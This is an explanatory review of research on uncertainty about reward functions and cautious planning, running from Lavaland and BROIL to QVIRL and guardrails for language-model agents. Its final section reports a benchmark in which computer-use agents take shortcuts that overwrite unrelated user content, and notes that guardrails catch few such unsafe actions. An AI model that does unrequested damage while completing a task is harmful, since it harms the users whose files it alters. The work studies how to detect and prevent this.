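Work on reward posteriors goes back to at least 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir published a method for inferring them from demonstrations. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the example of Alice and the lava into a simulation called Lavaland. The training maps contained 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case reward across the samples. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain, and it avoided lava much more often than a robot that took Alice's reward function literally.

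In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read some cells as grass while the other read them as the target. Alice's function might have relied on either sensor, and the training maps could not show which one she should have used. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

In a harder version, the robot had no direct signal for lava. It saw each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice fitted her reward function to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava. It did worse when Alice's function used the output of a terrain classifier instead of the raw numbers. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labelled some lava cells as targets. The robot's uncertainty about rewards could not correct the classifier's mistakes.

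The worst-case rule does not limit the probability of failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent following it avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. Under the first, route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 2. Under the second, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. The worst case is 5 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes A. If the robot instead measures each route against B, then A is worth +8 or −1 and B is always worth 0, so the robot takes B. Subtracting B's value changes the cautious choice, even though it doesn't change which route is better under either reward function. A chance constraint on the reward has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the lowest acceptable value. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the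 robot's typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

### Bounds on how much a learned policy loses

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward posterior to check a policy before deployment. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. The quantity they bound is the *policy loss*, the difference between the best possible total reward and the total reward of the robot's policy, both measured by the demonstrator's true reward function. The method works as follows:

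1. Sample many reward functions from the posterior, given the demonstrations.
2. Find the best policy for each one, and calculate how much the robot's policy would lose compared with it.
3. Sort the losses and use one near the top as the bound.

With 1,000 samples and a 5% limit, the third step uses the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, to allow for sampling error. The robot then believes its loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, which is a chance constraint on policy loss. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. If its bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before it lifts anyone.

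They tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. The true loss exceeded the bound 2% of the time, which is within the method's 5% limit. The average bound was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, on a scale where the sizes of the reward weights add up to 1. An older formula that does not use a posterior gave a bound of 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

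A driving experiment shows why it helps to concentrate on likely reward functions. Given one demonstration of collision-free driving, the method had to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Bound from the worst reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
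| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case method ranked the safe driver last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so a reward function based only on lanes could give a very low score to the safe driver, who prefers the right lane. But such a reward function is very unlikely given that the demonstrator kept avoiding other cars.

The 98% figure depends on assumptions that were true in the simulation. The demonstrations were perfect, the robot was right to trust them, and the true rewards came from the kind of distribution the robot assumed. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When the robot trusted these demonstrations too much, its bounds were often below the true loss. With less trust, the bounds were accurate again, but the designer has to know how much to trust the demonstrator.

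### Weighing the average against the worst cases

A bound like this can reject a policy but doesn't produce a better one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that finds the policy with the highest value of

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return

Both terms are calculated over the reward posterior. CVaR here means the average return under the worst fraction of reward functions, such as the worst 5%. The agent considers only the average when λ = 1 and only the worst cases when λ = 0.

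In the lava example, the shortcut has an average return of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the detour has a return of 8. The shortcut's average return in the worst 5% of cases is −0.3, so the robot takes the shortcut only if λ is above 0.81. If the standard deviation were 50, λ would have to be above 0.98. BROIL therefore responds to uncertainty that an agent maximising expected reward would ignore, but it doesn't limit the probability of a bad result. With λ = 0.9 and the original standard deviation, the robot takes the shortcut and has a 2.3% chance of an unacceptable return. Brown and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety.

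In one test, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone is cheap on average, but the agent believes there is a small chance that it is very expensive. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts when a machine was in the oldest of four states, and sometimes in the two states before that.

In another test, the agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and avoided red ones but didn't show how bad the red cells were. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a risk-neutral learner called MaxEnt IRL and a worst-case learner called LPAL. Both baselines tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each colour, which led to partly random routes that took longer to reach the exit. BROIL had a better average return and better worst cases than either. However, Brown and colleagues scored every policy on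 the posterior that BROIL had used for its optimisation, so the results show that the optimisation works, but not that the posterior was right about what the demonstrator wanted.

The reference point affected the route here as well. With λ = 0, BROIL went through a red cell when it used total return, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shorter route crossed fewer of them. When it instead measured return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells.

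BROIL needs a list of all the states and a known model of how actions change them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) introduced PG-BROIL, a version that needs neither and learns by trial and error. After each batch of practice runs, PG-BROIL scores the runs under every sampled reward function, finds the functions under which the current policy does worst, and gives these extra weight in the next update.

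The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which uses the same posterior but maximises the average reward, so any difference between the two should come from how they use the belief. In the first task, a robot had to learn from three pairs of ranked demonstrations to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a target, and in the tests an unfamiliar region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

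| Result per run | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Arm: steps in the unfamiliar region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the rubbish task, the average reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so a robot that maximised it had little reason to collect any. Many of the other plausible functions penalised staying in the white area, and all of them rewarded collecting rubbish, so the cautious robot collected more. Caution about the objective made the robot more useful as well as safer in this task.

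The arm task tests how agents handle a change between training and deployment. None of the demonstrations entered the unfamiliar region, so its weight in the posterior could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The average happened to be positive, so Bayesian REX often entered the region, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out. PG-BROIL's caution worked because the designers had given the region its own feature. In Lavaland, the classifier had no category for lava, and the cautious robot did much worse.

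In a boxing video game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7. For this game and the rubbish task, Javed and colleagues reported results for the best of several values of λ, which favours their method. The results for the arm and the game come from only three training runs each. Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 even in the worst cases, although training with λ = 0 optimises only for those cases.

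### Calibrated beliefs about rewards

Most methods for computing a reward posterior are slow because they have to solve a planning problem for every reward function they consider. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working in the opposite direction. Their method, QVIRL, learns a Gaussian belief about Q(s, a), the total reward the demonstrator could expect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then calculates the belief about the immediate reward from

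R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Subtracting is much quicker than planning. The highest of several Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian, so the method approximates it with one that is.

In a small example, an agent on a grid knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. It has seen one demonstration, which doesn't show whether crossing the tile is a good idea. Under the mean reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so the agent crosses. A risk-averse rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the reward lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around. The drop of 5.3 implies a standard deviation of about 2.65 in the value of crossing. Under a Gaussian belief, the probability that crossing is worse than going around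 is then roughly 15%. A chance constraint that limits this probability to 10% would also send the agent around, while a 20% limit would let it cross.

Bajgar and colleagues also checked the belief's calibration, which the earlier studies of BROIL did not. On 100 random 8×8 grids, they counted how often the true reward of a cell lay within the belief's 90% interval. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampling method, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an older approximation.

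They then used each belief to find two policies, one with the highest average return and one with the highest CVaR for the worst 10% of reward functions. In the table, a policy that acts at random scores 0 under the true reward and the best possible policy scores 100. The last column shows how all the policies perform under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Belief and policy | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% |
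|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, risk aversion improved the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average return over the posterior from 106.4 to 89.6. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that this is because QVIRL is less accurate about the tails of the posterior than about its mean. A belief can be well calibrated at 90% and still be a poor guide to the rare cases that a strict limit depends on. AVRIL gained much more from risk aversion because its average policy was worse than acting at random, which left a lot of room for improvement.

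The best policy under the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst 10%, because it freely crossed cells that the demonstrations had not covered. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so an agent with a strict limit on bad outcomes would reject the best policy.

As in the older studies, the true rewards came from the distribution the agent assumed, and the agent had the correct error rate for the demonstrator. When Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the wrong error rate, it generally did better with a rate that was slightly too high than with one that was slightly too low.

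QVIRL also worked on much larger problems, including two Atari games that it learned from raw images. In Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for the best method without a posterior. In a simulated moon landing, it put asking before acting into practice by using its uncertainty to choose which situations the expert should demonstrate, and it learned substantially faster than with random choices. But the study reported results for risk-averse policies only on the grids, and it did not set a limit on the probability of failure.

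### Guardrails for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking an unsafe action isn't enough for such agents, because refusing to steer a car towards safety can cause a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, also chooses a replacement action.

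ReGuard's main idea comes from control theory. The designer defines a *failure margin*, which is positive when the situation is safe and negative after a failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that the car will ever have if it does everything possible to stay safe. If a proposed action leads to a situation with a negative value, failure would then be unavoidable, so the guardrail overrides the action.

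Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate this value by trial and error in a simulator. In the driving test, each model had to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
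| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the language models without special training, but it still failed in almost one run in five. It also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions that would lead to a crash despite its attempts to prevent one. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do.

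In a second test, an agent had to keep a shopping basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, while the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five. In a third test, ReGuard's advice to a driver simulated by another language model reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The prompt already contained the correct steering action, so this test measured how persuasive the advice was, not whether ReGuard could work out what to do.

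ReGuard has no belief over objectives, because the designer fixes the failure set in advance. It also lacks a full belief about the state. Pandya and colleagues start from a POMDP but treat the agent's internal summary of its observations as a single estimate of the true state. They mention a stricter version that would require every state compatible with the summary to be safe, which is worst-case planning. The study sets no limit on the probability of failure, so its 18.8% failure rate can't be compared with a target.

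Specifying the failure set in advance is reasonable for a car or a budget, but much harder for an agent that uses someone's computer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this case in *OSGuard* with 45 computer tasks. Every instruction was harmless, and the agent could complete the original version of each task. They then changed files, permissions or settings so that an easy shortcut would do damage the user had not mentioned, such as overwriting unrelated content. They always left a safe way to finish the task. Much like the household robot with the loose papers, the agent was not told what it had to leave alone.

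The best guardrail reduced the number of tasks the agent completed unsafely only from 17 to 15, and left the number it completed safely at 28. The same guardrail had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, although it did substantially worse on actions from the modified tasks. Accuracy on single actions was therefore a poor predictor of whether the guardrail would prevent damage over a whole task.

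In this benchmark, a guardrail outputs one of three labels rather than a probability that the user would object, so the results cannot show whether a stated limit on that probability would hold. Testing such a limit would also take many more than the benchmark's 45 tasks. If an agent completed all 45 without doing any damage, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 6.4%.
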